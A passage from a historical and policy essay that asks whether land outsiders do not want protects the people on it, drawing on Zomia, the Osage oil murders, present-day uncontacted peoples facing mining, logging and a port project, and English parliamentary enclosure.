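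Olalde and colleagues suggest that the wetlands were unsuitable for the kind of farming practised on the loess, so the farmers had little reason to move in. Leiden University (2026), where several of the researchers work, lists way of life and social structure as causes alongside the landscape. The foragers exchanged pottery styles, ideas and marriage partners with the farmers, so they were not isolated or ignored. DNA can't show how peaceful the relationship was. But the case fits the idea that people can hold rich land for a very long time if their neighbours can't use it.

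This protection eventually failed. Farming in the wetlands became more intensive when the ard, a simple plough, arrived in about 3000 BCE. From about 2500 BCE the people buried there belonged to the Bell Beaker culture, named after its pottery, and only 13 to 18 per cent of their ancestry came from the region's earlier population. This time both men and women had come from outside.

Nobody knows what caused that migration or whether the plough contributed to it. The replacement could have been gradual, because the researchers had genomes from only three people who lived shortly before it, and several centuries may separate those people from the first Bell Beaker burials. Even so, foragers and their descendants had remained in the wetlands for about 3,000 years after farmers settled nearby, whereas similar changes on the colonial frontiers often took decades.

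### Hill peoples who were hard to tax

The political scientist James C. Scott made the best-known argument that people can protect themselves by living where a state gains little from ruling them. *The Art of Not Being Governed* (Scott 2009) is about Zomia, the highlands that stretch from central Vietnam to north-eastern India, which cover 2.5 million square kilometres and have about 100 million inhabitants. Scott argued that most of the hill peoples descended from runaways who, over some 2,000 years, had fled slavery, conscription, taxes, forced labour, epidemics and war in the valleys. Lowlanders often regarded them instead as relics of an earlier stage of history.

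The lowland kingdoms had plenty of land and too few people. Scott puts the population density of Southeast Asia in 1600 at 5.5 people per square kilometre, compared with about 35 in India and China. Rulers therefore raided for captives and tried to settle them around the court, where they could grow irrigated rice. If a ruler demanded too much, his subjects could leave for the frontier.

Mountains made the runaways hard to follow. Scott calls this the "friction of terrain." An army that could march quickly across a plain might take days to reach a few scattered villages, and then find them empty. The villagers moved often, and many had no chief whom a king could defeat or bribe.

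Crop choice also mattered. Rice ripens all at once, so a tax collector knows when to arrive and can see how much there is. In *State Evasion, State Prevention*, a chapter of the same book, Scott explains that someone who wanted to frustrate a state would grow a mixture of scattered root crops that ripen at different times, which a collector would have to dig up patch by patch. He calls such landscapes and their inhabitants "fiscally sterile", meaning that a state could get no revenue from them, although hill peoples traded busily with the lowlands.

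In Scott's account, people deliberately made themselves less useful to the state, and it worked. This supports the view that irrelevance can protect people, as does the Putumayo, where people were exploited because their labour was useful. But in both places the danger was that a stronger party would capture people for their labour. A ruler who wants workers has no reason to climb a mountain to reach people he cannot tax or hold, but growing crops of little use to him does not protect them if he wants the mountain itself.

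Historians have found many faults in Scott's evidence. Victor Lieberman (2010), in *A zone of refuge in Southeast Asia?*, found no Burmese-language sources in Scott's notes. He also lists dating errors, such as Scott's placing of an 1827 revolt in the late nineteenth century. A more serious objection is that Scott gives very few reliable examples of people moving from the lowland kingdoms of Southeast Asia into the hills. Some of his examples are of people who moved within the hills, and others are of people who fled China. Scott did name China as the state that most hill peoples were avoiding, so this objection weakens his account of Burma and Siam more than his general idea.

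Lieberman also thinks Scott underestimates how far kings could reach. Scott argued that a court could seldom obtain grain or labour from more than 300 kilometres away, but Burmese capitals collected large amounts of rice from 700 kilometres away. People beyond a king's reach were still not safe from their neighbours. Hill groups raided each other for slaves, sold some to the lowlands and kept many for themselves.

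The anthropologist Bernard Formoso doubts that hill peoples normally avoided lowland states. In *Zomian or zombies?* (2010), he argues that they compromised and cooperated with these states more often than they opposed them. If he is right, some hill peoples may have kept their autonomy partly because they were useful to the lowland kingdoms.

### How the shelter ends

Scott warned that his argument makes little sense for the period after the Second World War. Railways, all-weather roads, telephones, aircraft and helicopters let governments send soldiers and officials to places that had once taken weeks to reach. Governments also came to want the timber and minerals in the hills, and they moved land-hungry people there from the valleys. Hill land had become both easier to take and more valuable to governments, which made displacement more likely.

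Technology has done the same to land that was once too difficult to farm. Medupe and colleagues note that many parts of Africa where people recently lived by foraging or shifting cultivation now have intensive agriculture. Engine-drilled boreholes supply water for irrigation, chemicals control tsetse flies, and electric fences keep elephants away from crops. Hunters with guns had already killed most of the elephants. By one estimate, Africa south of the Sahara could support about 27 million elephants before firearms spread in the early nineteenth century, and only about 415,000 were left in 2016.

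Land is therefore worthless only at the technology and prices of the time. Either can change because of people far away who have never heard of the inhabitants. For instance, uncontacted people live in the forests of Halmahera in Indonesia, which demand for nickel has made valuable.

How long poor land protects the people living on it depends heavily on how often a new technique or a higher price makes such land worth taking. Suppose the chance of this happening to a territory is 1 per cent in any decade. The territory then has about a 90 per cent chance of staying unwanted for a century. If the risk is 10 per cent a decade, that chance falls to about 35 per cent over one century and 12 per cent over two. These figures are invented, but they suggest why poor land might have protected people for millennia when farming methods changed slowly, and for much less time once industry created new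 uses for land.

### The Osage

The Osage, a Native American people, chose poor land hoping it would keep them safe. After settlers overran their reservation in Kansas, the Osage gave it up in the early 1870s and bought nearly 1.5 million acres (about 6,000 square kilometres) from the Cherokee, in what is now northern Oklahoma, for about 70 cents an acre. Wah-Ti-An-Kah, an Osage leader, is said to have recommended the land in a speech because it was hilly and white people would not come to land they couldn't plough.

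He was right that the land was bad for crops, but cattle owners soon paid to graze their herds on the prairie. In 1897 drillers found oil. Over the next two decades cars and trucks created a vast market for it, and the rocky reservation became one of the most valuable pieces of land in the United States.

American law recognised the Osage's title to their land, an advantage the San never had. When Congress divided the surface of the reservation among individuals in 1906, the Osage managed to keep the oil and gas under it as common property. Each of the 2,229 people on the tribal roll received a headright, an equal share of the income. In 1923 the Osage took in more than $30 million, or about $13,000 for each headright. That was nearly 30 times what they had paid for the whole reservation, before allowing for inflation.

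Oil companies could get the oil by paying for leases, so they had no need to drive the Osage out, but other people went after the money the leases brought in. Federal law let officials declare an Osage adult incompetent to manage his or her own affairs, and they usually based the decision on ancestry. Local courts then appointed a guardian, typically a white lawyer or businessman, who controlled the person's spending. In 1921 Congress tightened the system by limiting Osage adults without a certificate of competency to $4,000 a year of their own money, paid in quarterly instalments.

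Guardians had many ways to steal. A guardian could buy a car and sell it to his ward for several times the price, or send the ward to a shop that overcharged and shared the profit with him. A government study estimated that guardians had taken at least $8 million directly from Osage accounts before 1925.

A headright could also pass to an heir, and the heir did not have to be Osage. William Hale, a wealthy white rancher, had a nephew, Ernest Burkhart, who was married to an Osage woman named Mollie. In May 1921 somebody shot her sister Anna Brown dead. Their mother died two months later, probably of poison, and in 1923 a bomb destroyed the house of another sister, Rita Smith, killing her, her husband and their servant. The deaths concentrated the family's headrights in Mollie's hands, and Ernest stood to inherit them from her. Mollie was ill, and investigators suspected that someone was poisoning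 her too.

The Osage asked the federal government for help, and agents of the Bureau of Investigation, later the FBI, eventually built a case. Burkhart pleaded guilty in 1926, and a jury convicted Hale in 1929 of arranging the murder of another Osage man, Henry Roan. Both received life sentences. By then the usual count of suspicious Osage deaths in the early 1920s was at least 24. Most of these cases never led to a conviction, and the true number of murders was probably much higher.

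The Osage mattered economically in those years. They were among the best customers in Oklahoma, so shopkeepers, builders and car dealers had reason to want them alive. But that did not restrain a husband or guardian who could gain more from a particular death. In 1925 Congress barred anyone who was not Osage from inheriting a headright from a person of half or more Osage ancestry, which removed much of the motive for marrying into a family and killing its members.

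## Uncontacted peoples today

Almost nobody wants to hire uncontacted peoples or trade with them, so they are a present-day test of whether economic irrelevance protects a people. Most live by hunting, fishing and gathering, and some also grow crops. Outsiders who want anything from them usually want their land, for its timber, minerals or location.

"Uncontacted" peoples know that outsiders exist, and many descend from people who met them and fled, so the term can mislead. In 1894 the private army of Carlos Fitzcarrald, a Peruvian rubber baron, massacred many Mashco Piro on the upper Manú River, and the survivors retreated into the headwaters. Some Brazilian anthropologists prefer to call such groups refugees in their own land. Uncontacted groups often warn strangers away by leaving crossed spears or snares on hunting paths.

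*Without stronger protections, uncontacted Indigenous groups could vanish within a decade* (Grattan, 2025) quotes Fiona Watson, research director of Survival International, who traces these groups' isolation to a long history of attacks, enslavement and epidemics. "They don't need anything from us," she says. The lack of economic interest is therefore mutual, similar to what Schmidhuber expects between humans and superintelligent machines.

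### Counting people who hide

In October 2025 Survival International counted at least 196 uncontacted peoples or groups in ten countries. South America has 188 of them, including 124 in Brazil, while Asia has six and the Pacific has two. These peoples avoid strangers and cannot be counted directly, so the count draws on the organisation's own fieldwork and on information from Indigenous organisations, academics, lawyers and government agents. Survival International's researchers spend long periods with neighbouring communities and recently contacted people.

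The 196 groups include whole peoples, such as the Sentinelese of India, and parts of larger peoples, such as the Hongana Manyawa of Indonesia, some of whom live in settled villages. The total depends on how much proof one requires. FUNAI, Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, for years listed 114 reports of isolated groups but had confirmed only 28. Outsiders have documented more groups over the past 25 years, partly because miners and loggers have forced some into view, so a higher count doesn't mean that more groups exist.

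Survival International found that resource extraction threatens 96 per cent of uncontacted groups. Logging threatens nearly 65 per cent, mining more than 40 per cent and agribusiness more than 20 per cent. Many groups face several threats at once. Drug traffickers endanger more than 30 per cent, missionaries are trying to reach more than one group in six, and government infrastructure plans threaten at least 38 groups. These figures count the groups exposed to each danger but don't measure how likely it is to destroy them.

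The organisation also warns that almost half of the groups, more than 90, could be wiped out within ten years if present activities continue. That would mean losing about nine groups a year, far more than outsiders have recorded recently, although a small group could die out without anyone noticing.

Survival International campaigns for these peoples and has reason to stress the danger. Daniel Aristizabal, secretary of the international working group on peoples living in isolation and initial contact, told the environmental news service Mongabay that he didn't have enough information to endorse the ten-year figure, though he too thought the world was at a tipping point. Nobody has published a way to calculate the probability, so the figure is best read as a warning about what could happen.

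### Two islands under one government

The Sentinelese live on North Sentinel Island, in India's Andaman Islands. The island covers about 60 square kilometres and probably has no more than a few hundred inhabitants. In 1880 a British officer, Maurice Portman, carried off two adults and four children. The adults soon died, and he sent the children back with presents. Indian officials occasionally visited with gifts from the 1960s until the 1990s, when the government gave up trying to establish contact. A 1956 regulation bars outsiders from the island, and Indian patrols watch the water around it.

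The islanders also defend North Sentinel Island themselves. They killed two fishermen in 2006 and John Allen Chau, an American missionary, in 2018. Indian police arrested people who had helped Chau get there, but the authorities left his body on the island and punished no islander. On colonial frontiers, by contrast, the killing of a settler often led to a massacre. Patrols failed to stop another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, from landing and leaving a can of cola and a coconut on the beach, but police arrested him in March 2025 for breaking the ban on visits.

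India gives up very little by leaving North Sentinel alone. The island is small, reefs surround it, and it has no natural harbour or known minerals.

The same government and regulation are supposed to protect the Shompen, who live in the rainforest of Great Nicobar, at the southern end of the same island chain. There are an estimated 100 to 400 Shompen, and most refuse contact. Great Nicobar lies near the entrance to the Strait of Malacca, one of the world's busiest shipping routes, and India plans to build a port, an airport and a city on the island. Khandekar and Nair (2026), in *It's one of the world's most isolated islands. Here come the bulldozers*, put the cost at $9 billion.

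Roy reports in *Supreme Court says Calcutta High Court can decide petitions against Great Nicobar* that the port would handle 14.2 million standard containers, and the airport 4,000 passengers in its busiest hour. That is at least ten times as many passengers as there are Shompen. The plan also includes a power plant and a township. Mongabay reports that the project would destroy large areas of the Shompen's forest, including pandanus trees, one of their main foods. In February 2024, 39 genocide scholars told the Indian government that going ahead would amount to genocide.

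The government replies that the project will not displace the Shompen, and defends it on grounds of national security. Even without evicting anyone, settlers in a new city nearby could bring infections and drive away game, which might prevent the Shompen from continuing to live as they do.

Petitioners in the Calcutta High Court argue that officials broke the Forest Rights Act when they obtained consent for the project. The central government tried to have the case thrown out, but India's Supreme Court refused on 5 October 2026, as The New Indian Express' *SC dismisses Centre's plea against maintainability of PILs in HC* (2026) reports. The Supreme Court asked the high court to hear all the petitions on 25 and 26 November.

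### Nickel under the forest

About 500 Hongana Manyawa refuse contact on Halmahera, an Indonesian island with large nickel deposits. Manufacturers use nickel in stainless steel and electric car batteries. More than half of the group's territory now lies within mining and logging concessions, according to Survival International research cited in *Uncontacted Indigenous group under threat from nickel mining* (Heath 2026). Mining roads cut into the forest, and the mine has dammed and diverted rivers. The companies expect to finish mining in about 30 years.

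Indonesia has strong reasons to continue. It banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 so that companies would process it in the country. *From raw ore to EV power* (2026), published by the state news agency Antara, reports that export revenue from nickel and its products rose from $3.3 billion in 2017 to $33.9 billion in 2024, and that the economy of North Maluku, the province that includes Halmahera, grew by 34 per cent in 2025. On 8 October 2026 President Prabowo Subianto opened four industrial projects at Weda Bay, on Halmahera, and began construction of seven more. Investment in the eleven projects totals $10.2 billion.

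The authorities can stop the mine when they choose. Karyza (2026) reports in *Mining operations at Weda Bay Nickel restart after four-month halt* that work resumed in September only after the authorities gave permission.

Public pressure has had some effect, though how much is unclear. Survival International says that campaigning has disrupted the companies' plans and that one major partner has withdrawn. But when the German chemical company BASF dropped plans for a refinery at Weda Bay in 2024, it cited changes in the nickel market. Some potential buyers of the nickel have made statements supporting uncontacted peoples' rights.

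The French group Eramet holds 37.8 per cent of the venture that owns the mine, and the Chinese company Tsingshan holds 51.3 per cent. Karyza (2026), in *Haji Isam reportedly weighs bid for Eramet’s stake in Weda Bay Nickel*, reports that an Indonesian coal tycoon is considering buying Eramet's stake. Campaigners might find an Indonesian owner harder to embarrass than a French company with European investors and customers.

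### The Mashco Piro and the loggers

More than 750 Mashco Piro live in the forests of south-eastern Peru and across the border in Brazil. In 2002 Peru created a reserve of 829,941 hectares (about 8,300 square kilometres) for them and other isolated peoples, but the reserve left out land they used. A government study recommended enlarging it in 2016. By then the state had granted logging concessions in the excluded area. It had had reasonable evidence of isolated people there since 1999, according to a United Nations report summarised in CBS News' *Half of uncontacted Indigenous tribes "could be wiped out" in 10 years*.

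Loggers have since died in encounters with the Mashco Piro. In 2022, arrows hit two loggers who were fishing, and one died. In 2024, at least two more loggers died, and it remains unclear whether they or their colleagues killed any Mashco Piro. The Forest Stewardship Council, which certifies timber from responsibly managed forests, suspended its approval of one company in the area, then withdrew it permanently in 2025. Survival International says logging has continued anyway.

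In late October 2026 a government commission again refused to enlarge the reserve, according to Sierra Praeli (2026), in *Perú*. ABC News' *Peru's move to reconsider protections for Mashco Piro raises fears* (2026) describes the decision more mildly, as a choice to re-examine the 2016 study. Either way, the concessions remain in force. Ramon Rivero, who once ran the government office for isolated peoples, wants Peru to complete the enlargement and consider compensating the logging companies for the rights the state sold them.

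Indigenous organisations have also taken Peru to court. FENAMAD, a federation of Indigenous communities in the region, asked the Inter-American Commission on Human Rights for emergency protection in 2005 and received it in 2007. In 2022 the commission found that Peru had violated the isolated peoples' rights. Peru did not comply with the commission's recommendations, so the case went to the Inter-American Court, which held a hearing in September 2026. Peru argues that it has adopted laws, protocols and monitoring systems. FENAMAD answers that Peru doesn't put them into practice.

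### How no-contact policy works

For most of the twentieth century, Brazilian officials used gifts to draw isolated groups out of the forest. So many people died after contact that FUNAI reversed the policy in 1987. Its agents now protect the land and let the people living there decide whether to seek contact. They initiate contact only when a group's survival is at risk.

The government must first establish that a group exists. Field agents look for footprints, abandoned shelters, arrows and broken branches, and fly over the forest to photograph gardens and houses. The better isolated peoples hide, the harder it is to prove that the land is theirs, and a company that wants the land can deny that anyone lives there.

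While it investigates, FUNAI can quickly issue a temporary order that bars outsiders from the land. In 2021, under President Jair Bolsonaro, the agency renewed the order protecting the Piripkura for just six months. Only a few Piripkura are known to survive. Land grabbers who expect an order to lapse have a reason to move in early and wait.

Demarcation gives more lasting protection. Officials study and map the territory, hear objections, mark the boundary and send the result to the president for approval. The process can take many years. Brazil's constitution then gives the people permanent possession of the land, although the state still owns it.

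Someone still has to guard the boundary. FUNAI staff stop boats at posts on the rivers that lead into some territories, and the agency also sends out patrols. But a few posts cannot close off a territory the size of the Javari Valley, which covers about 85,000 square kilometres and has more isolated groups than any other Indigenous territory in Brazil. Gunmen repeatedly fired on one of the valley's posts in 2018 and 2019. In 2022 illegal fishermen killed the British journalist Dom Phillips and Bruno Pereira, a former FUNAI official who was helping local Indigenous people organise patrols.

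Policy also changes with the government. Under Bolsonaro, an evangelical pastor ran FUNAI's unit for isolated peoples and had access to their locations. Watson says evangelical missionaries wanted to force contact to save souls. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva has since increased budgets and patrols.

Peru's reserve system dates from a 2006 law. Indigenous organisations usually propose a reserve, and a preliminary study then has to show that isolated people live there. A commission from several ministries and other bodies votes on the study. If the government recognises the people, a second study sets the reserve's boundaries. Staff, some of them Indigenous, watch the rivers from control posts.

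Peru's system can fail at each stage. The commission that refused to enlarge the Mashco Piro's reserve also rejected the preliminary study for another proposed reserve, Atacuari, which stalled the proposal before anyone could draw a boundary. The Mashco Piro's reserve is older than the law, and after 20 years the government still hasn't converted it to the new legal category. Even in a complete reserve, the law lets companies extract natural resources when the authorities find a "public necessity", as a lawyer for the Indigenous side explains in ABC News' *Peru faces human rights court over protections for isolated Indigenous peoples* (2026).

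### Should governments make contact first?

In 2015 the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill argued in a *Science* editorial that governments should plan contact with isolated groups. They had studied epidemics in the Amazon together, and Hill had seen how much the newly contacted Ache could benefit from good care.

Walker and Hill doubted that governments could keep miners, loggers and traffickers out for ever. They argued that if contact will come anyway, a prepared team with interpreters, doctors and supplies is much safer than a chance meeting with a sick logger. They also thought that many isolated groups were too small to survive in the long run. In their view, isolation is often a choice made under threat and with poor information. People who had left isolation told researchers that fear of being killed or enslaved had kept them in the forest, and that they had wanted tools and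 dealings with other people.

Survival International and many Brazilian specialists strongly opposed the proposal. They argued that these peoples have a right to refuse contact and make their refusal clear with warning signs and arrows. They also doubted that a state unable to keep loggers out of a forest would provide doctors there for years. Many Arara had died even with doctors present. Opponents also feared that officials would use planned contact to open up land for business.

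Whether planned contact is safer depends partly on how likely unplanned contact is. Suppose that unplanned contact would kill 60 per cent of a group and planned contact 10 per cent. Planned contact would then cause fewer deaths on average only if the chance of unplanned contact were above one in six. If the doctors left early and planned contact killed 30 per cent, that chance would have to be above one in two. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for any particular group. Governments can also lower the chance of unplanned contact by guarding the land.

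A case from 2014 supports both sides. A small group from the Xinane River, near Brazil's border with Peru, approached an Ashaninka village and caught influenza. A government medical team treated them and they recovered, which supports Hill's view that prompt care can save people. But the group had chosen to make contact, and reported that outsiders had attacked their people, so they might not have needed to come out if they had been better protected.

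Contact also affects a people's legal position. International standards require a people's free, prior and informed consent before outsiders exploit their land. Nobody can safely ask an uncontacted people for consent, so the Forest Stewardship Council and Survival International treat their land as off limits. After contact, a company or government can ask for consent, and people weakened by illness and dependent on outsiders for medicine may find it hard to refuse.

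Planned contact seems justified when a group is in immediate danger and a medical team can stay for years, but Brazil's policy already allows contact in such emergencies. Walker and Hill's case for making planned contact a general policy is weaker, because it relies on the same governments that fail to provide guards.

### Deliberate and incidental harm

Much of the danger to isolated groups today comes from people who want nothing from them and may never see them. Loggers' machines frighten off game, a worker with influenza can start an epidemic, and illegal gold miners in Yanomami territory poison rivers and fish with mercury. Survival International considers mining and ranching at least as likely as guns and violence to cause mass deaths among uncontacted peoples.

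Other harm is deliberate. Criminals in the Amazon murder Indigenous people who get in their way. Mongabay reports that local militias on Halmahera have said they are "at war" with the Hongana Manyawa and have entered the forest to kill or kidnap people. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the Indonesian government forced many Hongana Manyawa to settle. In one settlement of a couple of hundred people, 50 to 60 reportedly died within two months. The officials intended to move people but probably not to kill them. Similarly, missionaries who force contact mean to save people but may infect them.

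The mine and the port are also deliberate harms, because those taking the land know that people live there. Survival International says that the companies on Halmahera have known about the uncontacted Hongana Manyawa for at least a dozen years. The Indian government knows where the Shompen live. The genocide scholar Mark Levene argues that a company working on such land bears "direct and knowing responsibility" for the outcome, whether or not it wants anyone to die. As in colonial Australia, those responsible have been warned repeatedly, so ignorance is a poor excuse.

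### Unwanted land or enforced law?

The four cases differ mainly in what the land is worth to others and in who is willing to protect it.

| People | Value of the land to outsiders | Enforcement | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinelese | Very low | Patrols, arrests and the islanders' own arrows | Still in possession of the whole island |
| Mashco Piro | Moderate, for timber | A reserve that leaves out land they use | Enlargement refused, regional court case pending |
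| Shompen | Very high, for a port | The same regulation as for the Sentinelese, and a court challenge | Project planned, high court case under way |
| Hongana Manyawa | Very high, for nickel | Weak, mostly pressure on companies | More than half of their territory in concessions |

Being unwanted as workers has probably helped these peoples. During the rubber boom, armed men hunted people in these forests to make them collect latex. The trade collapsed when plantations in Asia began to produce cheaper rubber, and groups that had fled could then live for decades in remote forest that few outsiders wanted. But being unwanted as workers does not protect them from a company that wants the trees or the ore.

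Irrelevance also makes the law harder to enforce. Critics quoted by Grattan say governments see uncontacted peoples as politically marginal because they don't vote. At the Cape, too, officials had little reason to spend money protecting the San. Perhaps for this reason, campaigners stress that uncontacted peoples preserve forests everyone needs to slow climate change, rather than relying on the argument that they should be left alone. In effect, campaigners are arguing that these peoples are useful.

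The two Indian islands suggest that the value of land matters more than the wording of the law. In the displacement condition, the law should add to N, the penalty that a newcomer expects. But on Great Nicobar, the government that wants the port also enforces the regulation and can change the boundaries of the protected area, so the law is weak protection against it. The law has not been tested in this way on North Sentinel, so the island's safety is little evidence of what India would do if somebody found a use for it.

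Law still offers some protection when the land has only moderate value. Peru and the Mashco Piro's defenders mostly dispute concessions on land left out of the reserve, which suggests that the boundary has restrained the state from selling logging rights inside it. India's courts have allowed the challenge to the port to continue against the government's wishes.

But outside enforcement is often too slow or too weak. The Inter-American Court has no police, and loggers worked throughout the 21 years before its hearing. Certifiers and foreign customers can punish only companies that need their approval.

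Uncontacted peoples also depend on others to go to court for them, since they can't sue without giving up their isolation. FENAMAD and the neighbouring Yine speak for the Mashco Piro in court. On Great Nicobar, the Nicobarese, who are neighbours of the Shompen, have asked to join the case against the port. Hindustan Times' *Nicobarese tribal leaders ‘not necessary or proper parties’* (2026) reports that the Indian government told the high court in October 2026 that Nicobarese leaders were not "necessary or proper parties" to the case.

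## English commoners and Highland tenants

Unlike uncontacted peoples, English commoners could go to court, and the courts enforced many of their rights. Commoners grazed animals and gathered fuel on other people's land, and they often gleaned, picking up grain left after the harvest. *Who had access to common land?* (Shaw-Taylor, 2025) estimates that perhaps half of England and Wales was common land in 1500. Commons now make up about 3 per cent of English land. Landowners turned most of the former common land into exclusive private holdings, a process called enclosure, often by Act of Parliament from about 1750.

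The people who lost from enclosure in England shared a language, a religion and a government with those who gained. Enclosure therefore shows how an expanding economy can harm weak groups without foreign conquest and with little killing.

### What a household got from the commons

Much common land was used for private farming during part of the year. Each farmer owned or rented long, thin strips in the arable fields and grew crops on them. Everyone with grazing rights could put animals on the stubble after the harvest and on the meadows once the hay was in. Commoners could also graze animals on the waste (permanent pasture, heath, fen or moor), and in some places they cut peat, turf or gorse there for fuel.

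Grazing rights usually came with a holding in the common fields or with a particular cottage. A cottage right typically allowed two cows and six to ten sheep. The manor court, a local court that regulated farming, set these limits so that the pasture would last.

A cow gave a family milk, manure and a calf to sell. Writers in the 1790s and early 1800s put the average yearly profit from a cow grazed on the commons at about £5.55. Tan (2002), in *'The Bull is Half the Herd'*, considers this far too high because it assumes every cow calved every year. A cow that doesn't calve gives no milk, and Tan estimates that only two in three calved each year. That lowers the average profit to £2.48, or nearly seven weeks' wages for a male labourer.

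Even that smaller profit depended on cooperation. A poor family could not afford a bull, so village rules required certain landowners to put one on the common for everyone's cows. One landowner, Robert Ekins, was fined 13s 4d in 1740 for failing to do so. Tan calculates that a cottager who still had pasture after enclosure, but had to hire a bull, would make only £1.17 from the same cow. This helps explain why, as the agricultural writer Arthur Young noticed, people at Barton Mills in Suffolk sold all their cows even though they had received 20 to 25 acres of good land at enclosure.

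Women and children did most of the grazing, gathering and gleaning. Humphries (1990), in *Enclosures, Common Rights, and Women*, estimated the value of what they obtained, using the prices of common rights or their products where these were traded and the prices of similar goods elsewhere. She concluded that common rights mattered a good deal to working families, and that losing them made whole families more dependent on wages and wage earners. According to figures she cites, women in four south-eastern counties earned an average of about £5.20 a year in 1801–05. Even Tan's lower estimate for a cow is almost half of that. A family that worked hard at gleaning could also get bread for much of the winter.

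### How Parliament enclosed a parish

Before 1750, enclosing a whole parish generally required every landowner to agree. Many landowners enclosed parts of a parish piecemeal, but a few smallholders could block a complete reorganisation. An Act of Parliament could overrule them, through a procedure that Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2024) describe in *The Economic Effects of the English Parliamentary Enclosures*.

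Landowners who wanted enclosure first negotiated with their neighbours and hired a lawyer to draft a bill. They held a public meeting and fixed a notice to the church door on three summer Sundays. They then petitioned Parliament and submitted a list of all the landowners, with the value of each holding and whether its owner consented, dissented or was neutral.

Parliament measured consent to enclosure by the value of land. It set no official threshold until 1836, but in practice it usually expected the owners of three quarters or four fifths of the land to agree. Suppose that land in a parish is worth £1,000 a year. Three owners hold £800 of it, 20 smallholders have £10 each, and 60 families own nothing. The three large owners can enclose the parish with 80 per cent consent, even if all 20 smallholders object and without asking the 60 landless families.

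A committee of MPs, usually from the county concerned or a neighbouring one, checked each enclosure bill against detailed rules and heard objections. About one bill in five failed, often because its promoters had broken a procedural rule. J. M. Neeson's thesis, *Common right and enclosure in eighteenth-century Northamptonshire*, found that opponents had objected in Parliament to most of the county's successful bills.

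The bill also named the commissioners, usually three, who would divide the land. After it became law, a surveyor mapped the parish and the commissioners held meetings where people could claim rights. They interviewed residents about who used the commons and for what. Anyone who disagreed with a decision could appeal to a court. The commissioners then issued the award, a legal document that abolished the common rights, assigned each owner a compact block of land and laid out new roads. At Kingston Deverill in Wiltshire, the process lasted from June 1782 to August 1785.

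Owners then had to fence their new land and pay their share of the legal fees, survey and roads. These costs averaged at least £12 an acre, so the owner of 20 acres might have to pay £240, nearly five times what such a farm earned in a year. Some smallholders could not raise that much and had to sell.

### Who was compensated

Commissioners gave land to people who owned common-field strips or common rights. A cottage tenant could use the cottage's grazing right, but the right belonged to the landlord, who received the compensation. The tenant lost the grazing and got nothing in return unless the landlord chose to lower the rent.

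People who used the commons by custom, or simply because nobody stopped them, had an even weaker claim. A family might have gathered fuel on a heath for generations without any document proving a right to it. Humphries quotes the historian J. D. Chambers, who noted that such cottagers had no proprietary rights and so do not appear in the awards. English commissioners applied a test to their own countrymen similar to that of colonial law at the Cape, which recognised title deeds and fixed boundaries that the San lacked.

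Owners of small rights received some compensation, but Tan argues that it was seldom enough. A cottager who gave up a cow needed about 6.4 acres to be as well off as before, based on how much enclosure raised rents in the first decade of the nineteenth century. One who kept the cow needed about 3.4 acres. Most owners whose claims succeeded got no more than two or three acres, and many got less than one.

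Historians have found little corruption in enclosure, and commissioners generally followed the rules carefully. The historian E. P. Thompson nonetheless called it "a plain enough case of class robbery, played according to fair rules" that property owners had written. Enclosure could take away a livelihood without violence because Parliament decided which uses of land counted as property, and the commissioners then protected that property. A woman who gathered gorse could lose her access to it, even if the commissioner bore her no ill will, if he found that she owned nothing.

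But some supporters of enclosure did want to make labourers more dependent. Joseph Plymley, who wrote about farming in Shropshire, complained that the commons "operates upon their minds as a sort of independence" and led men to miss days of work. Robert Barclay thought farmers should sell hay to labourers who kept cows, because depending on their employer for hay would make them work more steadily. Both men valued commoners' labour and so objected to their independence. Queensland settlers regarded Aboriginal people in nearly the opposite way.

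### How many villagers had rights to lose

Historians disagree about how many of the poor had common rights in the first place. Shaw-Taylor matched the owners and tenants of common-field land and common-right cottages with their occupations. At Weston Turville in Buckinghamshire in 1798, labourers made up 64 per cent of the men, but more than 80 per cent of labouring households had no access to a common-right cottage. Farmers rented 69 per cent of these cottages, and some had as many as five. From this and similar villages, he concludes that about 85 per cent of farm labourers in the late eighteenth century had no access to common land. In an earlier article, *Parliamentary Enclosure and the Emergence of an English Agricultural Proletariat* (2001), he studied ten settlements in the south and east Midlands and argued that losing common rights can't have made most labourers there dependent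 on wages, because most of them had no common rights.

Neeson's research on Northamptonshire suggests that common rights were much more widespread. In *Commoners* (1993), she argues that the commons gave small landholders, craftsmen and landless labourers some independence. She estimates that about half of the villagers in the county's unenclosed parishes held land, and even a very small holding in the common fields gave its occupier the right to graze animals. In forests, fens and parishes with large wastes, people without land also collected firewood, gorse and much else.

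Shaw-Taylor and Neeson disagree partly because they count different people. Shaw-Taylor's 85 per cent covers only labourers, the poorest group, while Neeson also includes craftsmen and small farmers. But this doesn't fully explain the disagreement. At Weston Turville, fewer than 49 per cent of men could have had rights even if every man who wasn't a labourer had them, and Shaw-Taylor found that most craftsmen didn't. Northamptonshire villages may have been different, or the two historians may have read similar records differently.

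Shaw-Taylor and Humphries also count different uses. Shaw-Taylor's method can identify who had a legal right to graze a cow, but it would miss a family that gathered fuel without a recorded right or grazed an animal illegally. Humphries includes fuel and gleaning, which benefited more of the poor but were usually worth less than a cow. The Midlands evidence makes it unlikely that most labourers there lost a cow at enclosure. It is much weaker evidence that they lost nothing, and it is of little use for judging losses in forests and fens elsewhere.

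Enclosure also broke up many small holdings. Neeson's thesis found that when enclosure came to a Northamptonshire parish, often about two in three commoners gave up a tenancy or sold at least part of what they owned. The rate was half as high in nearby parishes that still had open fields, so ordinary turnover can explain only part of the change. *Neeson's commoners* (History of Public Space, 2019) quotes her conclusion, from land tax records, that the number of small owners and tenants fell outright.

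### Higher yields and fewer owners

It is hard to tell how much enclosure improved farming because landowners chose which parishes to enclose. For example, parishes that had already enclosed most of their land piecemeal had less to gain from an enclosure Act. Heldring and colleagues tried to solve this problem with a natural experiment. For each parish, they calculated how often Parliament had approved enclosure bills from the 350 nearest parishes. They argue that this approval rate affected the parish's chance of being enclosed but was otherwise unrelated to its farming.

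They estimate that parliamentary enclosure raised wheat yields by 45 per cent by the 1830s in parishes where the odds of success in Parliament could have decided whether the land was enclosed. For the average parish, they estimate a gain 75 to 78 per cent smaller, or roughly 10 to 11 per cent. They also found that enclosed parishes had more crop rotation, fewer bad roads and more turnips, which farmers grew to restore the soil.

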